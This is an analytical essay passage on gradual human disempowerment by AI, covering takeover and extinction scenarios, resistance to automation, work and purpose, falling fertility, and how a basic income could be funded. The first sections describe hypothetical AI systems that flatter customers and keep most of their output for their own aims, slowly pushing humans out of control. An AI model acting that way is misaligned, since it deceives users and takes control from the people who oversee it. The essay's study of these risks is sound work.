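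A critic on the LessWrong thread made the same point, jokingly asking what would stop a politician from winning an election by complaining that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. The critic wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with machines in charge rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. People who replied explained the general pressures again but did not provide such a story.

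Davidson then tried to write one, in which about twenty companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so the honest ones sell badly. To compete, people have to use AI systems that devote over 99 per cent of what they produce to their own aims and pass on the rest. Hardly anyone minds, because it has become respectable to say that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as anybody else's. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It also depends on imperfect alignment, so it does not support the claim that perfect alignment would fail.

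In his own essay, Alexander had worried about a similar gap. Companies start out serving human customers, and other companies start out serving those companies, so even a long chain should end with a person who wants something. He could imagine people dropping out of the chain only by accident. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human, and each is slightly off target, the mine could be badly off target. If each company passes on 99 per cent of what its customers really want, about 37 per cent remains after a hundred steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But errors need not add up like this, because a customer who gets the wrong thing usually complains. Alexander also did not expect the future to look like his story.

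According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his response to the paper that humans will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz thinks this is plainly wrong, since many people will deliberately let their systems act freely. He is right that owning something is different from controlling it. Shareholders in a large company, for example, own it without running it. But they still receive the dividends, and they can usually sell their shares or vote out the board. Anyone who argues that the owners of AI systems will be disempowered would also have to explain how they lose those rights.

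A nurse who had lost her job and her political influence might not care much whether twelve billionaires or no humans at all were in charge, but the difference is enormous for the future of the species. It also affects which remedies would work. Breaking up ownership would help against the billionaires, but it would do little about a gradual loss of control that nobody directs, and might even speed it up by adding competitors.

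### The missing resistance

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička notes that the feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, as if people would watch their influence disappear without forming parties, striking or rioting. He is suggesting that one of the numbers in the battery company's loop may well be negative.

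Earlier revolts support Jedlička's view. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He expects AI to produce larger movements, because many of the people it displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise. He imagines "AI loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or their independence. People may also resist a machine simply because they feel it limits their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

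Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Communist Party controls how companies in China use AI, and the United States leaves much more to the market. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", so all these societies would have to reach the same outcome despite their differences. Competition between them might bring that about, as in Critch's story, but it might also lead to quarrels that slow the process down. Jedlička describes one possible turning point, the "social singularity", when people's expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

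The criticism is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own and rules that require human oversight. But they present these as policies for governments to choose, and give little thought to whether angry crowds might force governments to adopt them. Mowshowitz expects the oversight rules to become a formality anyway, because people who cannot follow an AI's decisions will learn to approve whatever it proposes.

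Resistance can also fail, as Jedlička admits. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters had more success. Courts hanged some and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not come back on the old scale. A government that crushes a revolt may end up stronger than before. Societies have so far escaped the traps their inventions created, but Jedlička warns against taking much comfort from that, because a society that had not escaped would not be here to discuss it.

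### What people did in 2026

The public mood in 2026 fits Jedlička's account better than a picture of people lulled by cheap goods. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight and independent checks.

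Public opinion has changed much more than firms' behaviour. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and union campaigns, but concedes that protests are not yet large enough to halt AI's spread. The clearest success came in 2023, when American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. They won because the studios needed scripts, so their victory is good evidence of what people can do before full automation, but very little evidence of what they could do afterwards.

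Companies have given way on some points. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety campaigners complained that it was weaker than the main bill already there, and it would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because a company was helping to write the rules for its own industry, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but people made it retreat a little once they found out.

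In early December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That will be a real change if they keep to it, but auditors check whether an AI system is safe, which has almost no bearing on how many people a bank or a ministry replaces with it. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November, a few weeks after the poll. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

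Public opinion may just need time to affect policy through elections and parliaments. Most people may also think AI is moving too fast yet keep using more of it, because each of them has a deadline and colleagues who use it. They would then be in the same position as the owners of the shipping companies. A poll of what people would like everyone to do is weak evidence of what each of them will do alone.

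### The last step to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could "plausibly" lead to human extinction, but little of their long paper explains how. The summary has one sentence on it, about people losing their claim to the resources they need, and a short passage on the economy describes people who can no longer afford basic needs. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The thesis can hold without extinction as long as the loss of control is permanent. But that permanence needs its own argument, and revolts and differences between countries are reasons to doubt it.

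Critch describes more of a mechanism. His production web gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Oxygen is the least convincing example. Burning all the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use less than 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air, so companies would have to do something much more unusual than burn fuel to use it up. Farmland is much more vulnerable, since people already cover it with roads and warehouses. But for humans to die out this way, even the last farms would have to go, including those owned by rich people with every reason to defend them.

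Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic than the paper and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control. He argues that weaker groups, human or animal, have not fared well when they had to live alongside much more capable ones. That is true in many cases, but the stronger groups had not been built to serve the weaker ones. If the machines still followed instructions, as the paper assumes, somebody would only have to tell them to keep people fed.

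Davidson finds it hard to believe that people would fail to see their own deaths coming, and expects the incentive to prevent them to be enormous. The best reply is that the incentive might come too late. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when people die and when they no longer have any way out. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that people would have no way out within one to five years, but that extinction was ten to twenty years away, partly because robots are difficult to build. In Critch's story, people eventually agree that the companies are destroying them, but by then the factories are too well defended to close and everyone depends on what they make.

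## Losing purpose and having too few children

In Critch's story of the production web, people die because companies take their farmland, water and air. A species can also die out without anyone dying early, if too few people have children. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI might kill everyone, or nearly everyone, by who, if anyone, intends the killing. They explain that they leave out infertility and falling births because mass killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing.

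The fear about births is usually that life without necessary work is empty, and that people who live that way will have too few children to replace themselves. Čapek's *R.U.R.* joins these two claims without explaining how the first leads to the second. People who were bored could still have plenty of children. Only a lack of children would lead to extinction, and that could happen even if people were delighted with their lives.

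### Whether people need necessary work

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski, writing as FC (1995), argued that people need to have goals that take effort and to reach at least some of them. He called this need the "power process". He thought most people also need autonomy, meaning that they direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. He imagined a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, but becomes bored and demoralised, and may eventually become clinically depressed.

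People who can stay alive without effort often invent goals, and Kaczynski called pursuing these goals "surrogate activities". His example is Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who became a distinguished marine biologist. To test whether an activity is a surrogate, Kaczynski imagined that the person had to spend most of his time getting food and shelter in varied and interesting ways. If the person would not then feel seriously deprived without the goal, pursuing it is a surrogate activity. By this test, most science, sport and money-making are surrogate activities. Kaczynski thought they left many people unsatisfied, like the long-distance runner who always wants to run farther and faster.

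A runner who wants to run faster may still be enjoying herself, and a farmer who needs food also wants a better harvest next year, so wanting more is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. Kaczynski's argument also supports the fear of automation less than it seems to. He thought ordinary jobs had already stopped meeting the need for purpose, because keeping one took little more than obedience. If he was right, a clerk who loses his job to a machine loses his wage and routine but not much purpose.

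Kaczynski believed that people evolved to make a serious effort for their food. Moravec also appealed to the distant past but concluded that people are well fitted to be "idle rich". He wrote that in a good climate an afternoon of fishing or picking berries could provide for several days, which left the rest of the time for children, company and rest. He thought hard work was an emergency measure that civilisation made permanent.

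The anthropologist Richard Lee found in the 1960s that the !Kung of the Kalahari spent only about 15 to 20 hours a week getting food, though the total rose to a little over 40 hours when he included toolmaking and housework. The lower figure seems to support Moravec, but the !Kung had to do this work to eat. Their lives are evidence that people can be content with little necessary work, not that they can be content with none.

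The legal philosopher John Danaher would be glad to see jobs disappear. In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, he explains that his 2019 book argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always appreciate. He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life, because they could undermine human achievement, manipulate people and make the world harder to understand. People might merge with machines to keep up, but he doubts that this would be practical or pleasant. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue their goals in worlds that technology creates and sustains. Vector's review of the book, *Automation and Utopia*, reports that he expects this to preserve human agency and a meaningful connection to the real world.

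Kaczynski would have called nearly everything in Danaher's utopia a surrogate activity. They disagree about whether an invented goal can be worth pursuing. It seems that it can, as in golf. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts a pointless restriction because it makes the game worth playing. The greater danger in Danaher's proposal is political. People who spent their lives in virtual worlds might leave the real one to the machines, which would disempower them even if they were never bored.

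In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a more extreme "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort has no practical use at all. He calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could cope with it. Under "deep redundancy", even exercise and study become unnecessary, because tiny machines could condition people's muscles while they slept and brain editing could give them new knowledge. Bostrom is fairly optimistic even then, because AI could set people absorbing challenges, and they could still love and appreciate good things they had no part in making.

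In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) finds the discussion of leisure persuasive but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a loss of meaning. That is a gap, but full automation would cause only shallow redundancy, in which machines replace human labor but people still have reasons to do other things themselves. Even if robots delivered parcels more cheaply than postmen, people would still need to exercise to stay fit.

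### What happens to people who stop working

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a research team there in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of the 478 families lived on unemployment relief. The team collected diaries and household budgets, and timed people walking down the main street.

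The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly, stopped often and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Many gave up their political newspaper, even though the unemployed could buy it at a reduced price. Most of Marienthal's unemployed became resigned, whereas Duvenaud expects people without jobs to become full-time activists.

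They were also extremely poor, and the relief rules barred them from earning money through casual work. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had nearly twice the income per head of those classed as apathetic. The study therefore can't separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing money.

Lottery winners gain money and can choose whether to keep working. A famous American study from 1978 found that they were no happier than other people, but it included only 22 winners. In a much better study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, comparing people who had the same chance of winning. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect did not fade. The effects on everyday happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to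 chance. Other research on Swedish winners found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so most of them evidently kept working.

Trials of guaranteed income show something similar. In Texas and Illinois, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second. In a German trial, just over 100 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives. Everyone in these trials knew that the payments would end, so they had a good reason to keep a job.

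Retirement is usually permanent, but studies disagree about how it affects health. Hans Bloemen and colleagues found that when the Dutch government offered some civil servants early retirement, men who retired because of the offer were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within five years. In the United States, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among men rise by about 2 per cent at age 62, when many start claiming Social Security and stop working. Leaving work probably helps some people and harms others, depending on what the job was like and what they do next.

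### Being unemployed when nobody has a job

A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb helps separate the effects of joblessness from those of its stigma. They followed long-term unemployed people who reached retirement. These people's days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. The likely reason is that people expect the unemployed, but not pensioners, to work. The economist Andrew Clark similarly found that unemployment in Britain hurt people less if many others around them were also out of work.

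Much of the misery in Marienthal may therefore have come from poverty and from failing to do what society expected. A work-free economy with a generous universal basic income would remove both causes, but it would not replace everything a job provides. Jahoda later argued that jobs also give people a timetable, regular contact with others outside the family and a part in some shared purpose. Retired people can manage without these partly because they have decades of work behind them, and Moravec himself thought retirement communities were a poor model for this reason. Nobody has studied a society in which healthy twenty-year-olds expect that their work will never be needed.

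The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that a life without necessary work must be empty, though some people would probably find it empty.

### The mice of Universe 25

People who think comfort leads to childlessness often cite an experiment on mice. In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the American National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square. The pen, which became known as Universe 25, had 256 nest boxes, plenty of food and water, and no predators. He estimated that it had enough shelter for 3,840 mice and enough food for 9,500.

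Calhoun reported in *Death Squared* (1973) that the mouse population at first doubled about every 55 days. Growth slowed sharply at 620 mice and stopped at about 2,200. Young males who could not find a place in any group gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked one another. The dominant males became less able to defend their territory, intruders entered the nests, and mothers wounded or abandoned their young. Most of the mice that grew up in these conditions never learned to court or raise pups. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones" because they did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves, and had no scars.

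No mouse born after day 600 survived. By June 1972, 122 ageing mice remained, and Calhoun projected that the last male would die in May 1973. Distillations' *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022) reports that the colony had died out by spring 1973. Calhoun saw "no logical reason" why something comparable should not happen to people.

Calhoun's own explanation was mainly competition for social roles, not idleness. Far more young mice survived than in the wild, and none could leave, so too many adults competed for the available places in the hierarchy. According to Distillations, most of them faced much more competition than wild mice do. Calhoun's idea of social roles is the closest link to a work-free economy, which might also have fewer respected positions than people who want them. But people can create new positions, for example by starting a choir or a football league.

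The mouse population shrank partly because many pups died of neglect or injury, whereas in countries with low birth rates nearly all children survive and many adults choose to have few or none. Crowding is also a poor explanation for low human birth rates, since Finland has about 18 people per square kilometre and its women have about 1.3 children each.

Other mice may not even behave like Calhoun's. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, a sceptical essay on the experiments, found only two partial replications by other researchers. In one, Kessler's 1966 thesis, mice from four strains became extremely crowded, but their numbers then held steady, and they bred normally again after moving to less crowded pens. In the other, from 1971, the main colony stopped growing before it became overcrowded. Unlike Kessler's mice, those that Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden moved from Calhoun's crowded colonies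 to nearly empty pens hardly bred, even with healthy partners.

Inbreeding might explain some of the difference, since Universe 25 began with eight mice of a single laboratory strain. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* also suggests disease and says Calhoun did nothing to prevent or check for it, but he used mice from a carefully protected colony and tested for bacteria when the pen was fullest. Nobody knows for certain why his mice stopped breeding, so the experiment is a poor basis for forecasts about people.

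### Falling births in societies that still work

Demographers measure fertility as the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration, rather than exactly two, because some children die before they can become parents. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists United Nations estimates for the 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia is above that level, at 2.27, while India is at 1.93. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), 136 countries and territories are now below 2.1, compared with four in 1950, and South Korea is at 0.76.

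Global fertility may have just fallen below the replacement rate. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate global fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 children per woman. They put the replacement rate at 2.20 because death rates and the balance of the sexes vary between countries. They concede that a gap this small could be a measurement error. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN's main projection is 10.29 billion in 2084.

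These declines are happening in societies where people still have to work. Fertility was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia in 2025, and neither country has a large idle population living on what machines produce. Saudi citizens have had more help from oil money than most people, yet their country has the highest rate on MUFG's list. (Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have much lower rates, but most of their residents are foreigners, so the figures say little about citizens living on oil.)

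Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, smartphones, changing norms and other causes, and find that none can explain the whole decline in birth rates. They speculate that modern societies have made childlessness easier and large families more expensive, partly through long years of education and demanding careers.

A work-free economy could remove much of the expense of having children. Couples would not have to establish their careers first, and they would have all day to spend with their children. But it could also make childlessness more attractive, because machines would look after people in old age and people would have more to do in their free time. Nobody can tell from today's figures which effect would be stronger.

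The evidence on whether money leads people to have more children is mixed. Another study of Swedish lotteries found that men who won large prizes were more likely to marry and had more children, but found no clear effect on how many children female winners had. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that South Korea has spent almost $270 billion over 16 years to encourage births without stopping the decline. Neither the lotteries nor South Korea's spending gave everyone both money and free time for life.

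AI companions might also reduce births if people came to prefer them to human partners. In a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. The same year, researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people and found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and spent less time with other people. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Neither study measured marriages or births. Fertility had been falling for decades before these products existed, so they can't have started the decline, though they could deepen it.

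### How long extinction would take

Even very low fertility takes a long time to empty the world. If every woman has one child and replacement is 2.1, each generation is 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 48 per cent, as large as the one before. After 22 generations, 8 billion people would become

8,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 2.1)²² ≈ 650.

If a generation lasts 29 years, that would take about 640 years. At South Korea's rate, the population would fall below 1,000 in about 460 years. At 1.6 children per woman, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projects for the world in 2100, it would take about 1,700 years.

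Birth rates would have to stay that low for the whole period. Korean women averaged about six children in 1960, so a rate can change greatly within one lifetime. As the population shrank, land and houses would become plentiful, and governments would have centuries to try other policies. The calculation also assumes that people will keep dying at about the same ages as they do now, but advanced medicine might change that.

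### Groups that keep having children

A more serious problem is that the calculation uses the same number of children for every woman. Suppose instead that a community of one million people averages three children per woman, that all the children stay in it, and that the rest of the world averages one. The community triples relative to everyone else in each generation. After nine generations, or about 260 years, it has grown to 25 million while the rest have shrunk to 10 million. The world's population is then at its lowest point, about 35 million, and starts to rise.

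The Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel already have more children than this, averaging roughly six per woman. Parents also pass on some of their wish for a family, through upbringing and perhaps genes, so people who want children gradually become more common even outside such groups.

The trend would continue if enough of their children left and adopted the majority's habits. The invented community would stop growing if 30 per cent left in each generation, because only 2.1 of every three children would stay. With six children per woman, about 65 per cent would have to leave. Most Amish children currently stay, but nobody knows how many would if the outside world offered a comfortable life without work.

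Fertility can also fall within religious groups. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live in farming colonies in North America, averaged about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and now have roughly half as many. Minval Politika's *Рождаемость в мире опустилась ниже критического уровня*, a Russian-language report on the paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, says fertility is falling in religious and secular societies alike, with Israel's Jewish population as an exception. But this decline would lead to extinction only if every group fell below replacement and stayed there, because any group that remained above it would eventually make up most of humanity.

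Force could stop such groups more reliably than persuasion. China limited most couples to one or two children for decades, and a government with robot police could enforce a stricter limit, or secretly put contraceptives in the water as the owners do in *Manna*. The groups could also lose the land they need to raise large families. A pollutant or disease that made everybody infertile would be more dangerous, because even people who wanted children could not have them unless doctors found a treatment or could use stored eggs and sperm.

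Low fertility could also make other disasters more dangerous. A world of 35 million people would have fewer separate communities that could survive a pandemic or a breakdown of the machines that fed them. Its people might have lost control of the economy long before the population recovered.

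## How the fear compares with more moderate accounts of automation

Most economists who study automation expect it to put some people out of work and perhaps to widen inequality, but not to end human control. A chart from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the dispute over AI and jobs to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strong the job-creating forces are. The chart places the economist Daron Acemoglu among "the patient", and Dario Amodei and Anton Korinek among "the alarmed". The fear of a work-free economy depends on both questions, as well as on who would own the machines and whether people could later change course.

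### New work for people

In *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks that changes over time. Machines take over old tasks, which lowers labour's share of income. New tasks also appear, and people do these first because people are better than machines at unfamiliar work. If both processes happen at the same speed, labour's share stays stable no matter how many old tasks people lose.

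A year later, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation in the United States reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back about 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks added back only half of that, about 0.35 per cent.

The economist David Autor and his colleagues used census lists of job titles to find that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. Autor also hopes that AI will let people with less training do expert work, much as nurse practitioners now do some things that only doctors used to do.

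This account depends on people remaining better than machines at new tasks. The historical record strongly supports that assumption, but the pattern may end, as the pattern of new work for horses did. If machines can learn each new task as soon as it appears, new tasks can keep appearing without employing anyone. Restrepo's own later model of an economy with AGI, in which human work is a tiny part of the total, makes almost that assumption. The argument about new tasks is therefore a good reason to doubt that full automation is near, but it has little bearing on what would happen afterwards.

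### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change society gradually even if its abilities improve fast. They argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", and again in their newsletter of the same name, that a new ability affects people only once a company has turned it into a product, users have learned to work with it, and organisations and laws have adapted to it. Better AI does not remove these obstacles. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is well known.

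Each of these steps gives people a chance to shape the result, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast AI improves than about how people use it. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and do not try to predict what will come after the world they describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from programming, where AI is furthest ahead and few rules prevent firms from using it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has taken over much of the writing. In a study they cite of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the number of lines written about eightfold, but finished releases rose by only 30 per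 cent, so something other than writing code was holding the developers back.

There is good evidence that automation hasn't made human workers unnecessary so far, but claiming that it won't goes much further. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more decisions, and expect people to move on to harder ones. Under full automation, machines would make those better than people too. People would then keep their jobs only because somebody had to be accountable, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue laws and shared norms can require. Such a requirement may well be the right policy, but competition would give firms a reason to get around it.

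### Rich without wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of the automation company Mechanize, expect people to prosper without wages because most families own some assets and governments will provide the rest of their income.

Barnett and colleagues' main precedent is child labour, and they expect adult work to disappear in the same way. Farm families once needed their children to work from the age of about five. As machines made adults more productive, parents could afford to send children to school instead, and societies came to think that children should not work at all. Barnett and colleagues add that rich countries have raised public social spending from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. They argue that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics.

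Both trends are real, but they happened while states still needed workers, so they don't resolve Duvenaud's worry about what governments will do when they no longer need them.

Barnett and colleagues also compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up 6 per cent of the workforce. Qatari citizens get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. The example is awkward for Barnett and colleagues because Qataris, like Kuwaitis, live well but have little say in government. In November 2024 Qataris voted in a referendum to stop electing members of their legislative council, after only one election.

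The most striking figure in the essay concerns money. If American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult an average of more than $150,000 a year. The sum works. There are about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost

270,000,000 × $150,000 ≈ $40 trillion,

and ten times today's federal revenue is a little over $50 trillion. However, more than four-fifths of that revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and most of this comes from wages. If wages collapsed, revenue could not rise tenfold unless Congress first rebuilt the tax system.

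### Inequality that taxes could limit

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel respond to the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so when rich people accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Robots would end this check on inequality because they could use the hammers in place of workers. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who saved most and earned the best returns would pull steadily further ahead.

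Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for American income might settle around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Poor families' wealth is mostly in houses, which robots would not make more productive. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been giving their workers better equipment.

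Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, agreed worldwide. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates their forecast that the labour share will go to zero from their claim that such a tax is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The forecast could be right even if the claim is wrong. Trammell and Patel themselves suggest other measures, such as making it easier for small savers to pool their money and invest like large ones.

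A capital tax would be harder to enforce in a fully automated economy than it is today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after around a decade. At 100 per cent, which is conceivable if robots build robots, it would take no more than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might also outgrow all the others combined, and could then ignore their sanctions.

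Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of work. People have power if production depends on them, but also if they can do enough damage. Work used to keep people physically fit, and now they go to the gym instead. Trammell and Patel suggest that societies could similarly make a deliberate effort to keep power widely shared once jobs no longer did so. That is an important possibility, but the power to do damage is a grim thing to rely on. A government with robot police would have good reason to take it away, and weapons that gave every discontented citizen leverage over the state could also kill a great many people.

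### What could pay for a basic income

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for sharing the wealth. They point out that the effect of a universal basic income on inequality depends on who pays for it.

Taxing wages is a poor way to raise revenue in a highly automated economy. In a hypothetical country with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and a 30 per cent tax on wages collects 18, or 18 per cent of income. Automation then raises the country's income to 1,000 but cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, or 50. The same tax now collects 15, or 1.5 per cent of income. A 30 per cent tax on the other 950 would collect 285.

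Some economists have proposed a "token tax", a charge on each small chunk of text that an AI model processes. It might work well for a few years, but it fails under full automation because the share of income that goes to AI software dwindles along with the labour share. The table shows how Growiec and colleagues assess each proposal's prospects under full automation.

| Source of money | Prospects under full automation |
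|---|---|
| Tax on wages | Dwindles along with the labour share |
| Tax on AI services | Helps at first, then dwindles as software becomes abundant |
| Tax on consumption | Reduces inequality less than a capital tax does, and fails if machines use much of the output for their own purposes |
| Tax on land and energy | Hard to avoid, but natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Works like a capital tax and is harder to evade |
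| Tax on capital | Keeps up with the economy, but owners can move their capital, hide it or lobby |
| Universal basic capital | Grows with the economy automatically, as long as people cannot sell their shares |

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, or failing that a basic income funded by a capital tax and rising with capital income. The two could pay people the same amount, but they would create different incentives. A few families who owned the machines and paid the tax would have a reason every year to argue that the payments should grow more slowly than their profits, whereas there would be less to argue about if everyone owned a share. The shares must not be for sale, because people in debt would sell theirs and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before.

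If some essential tasks still required people, the problem would partly resolve on its own, because inequality would rise for a while and then fall back towards its old level.

Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that arguments about the economics of AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Growiec and colleagues say explicitly that their whole policy analysis assumes humanity avoids an AI takeover, because machines that ignored property rights would ignore tax law too. That is a sensible way to divide up the work, but it means that their paper gives no reason to worry less about losing control.

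The assumption also makes another problem easy to overlook. If AI systems reinvested their own earnings, inequality among humans might fall even as the human share of the economy shrank, and a government that judged its success by its citizens' Gini coefficient would then think things were improving.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue for a "post-growth" economy, which would aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits rather than to grow. For AI, this would mean caps on resource use, shared ownership, and a preference for tools over systems that act by themselves. The caps would directly address the danger that machines outbid people for land and energy. But a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals, so this plan needs at least as much international agreement as a capital tax.

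### How far automation has got

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper put the labour share at around 60 per cent. The two figures differ because they measure different things, not because workers have lost ten percentage points since the paper came out.

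The Commerce Department's figure counts only what employers pay their employees. It leaves out a self-employed plumber's earnings, even though most of that money is pay for her work. Long-run estimates of about 60 per cent usually count part of such earnings as labour income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) includes an estimate for the self-employed but covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP. Its labour share for the same quarter was 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

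Both measures have fallen. The Commerce Department's peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. The Bureau's was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has dropped by 11 points in the 26 years since. Much of the decline happened before AI could do anyone's job, and economists also blame cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive firms. At that pace, the Bureau's measure would take another 125 years to reach zero. Full automation would have to break with this trend, so the trend is only weak evidence that it is coming.

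Labour's share of income can also fall without machines replacing anybody. 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情*, a Chinese-language news report, puts employees' pay in Taiwan at a record low of 41.27 per cent of GDP in 2025. Officials there explain that the AI boom has enlarged Taiwan's electronics industry, which spends far more on equipment than on staff. Chip engineers are well paid, but most of their industry's income goes to capital.

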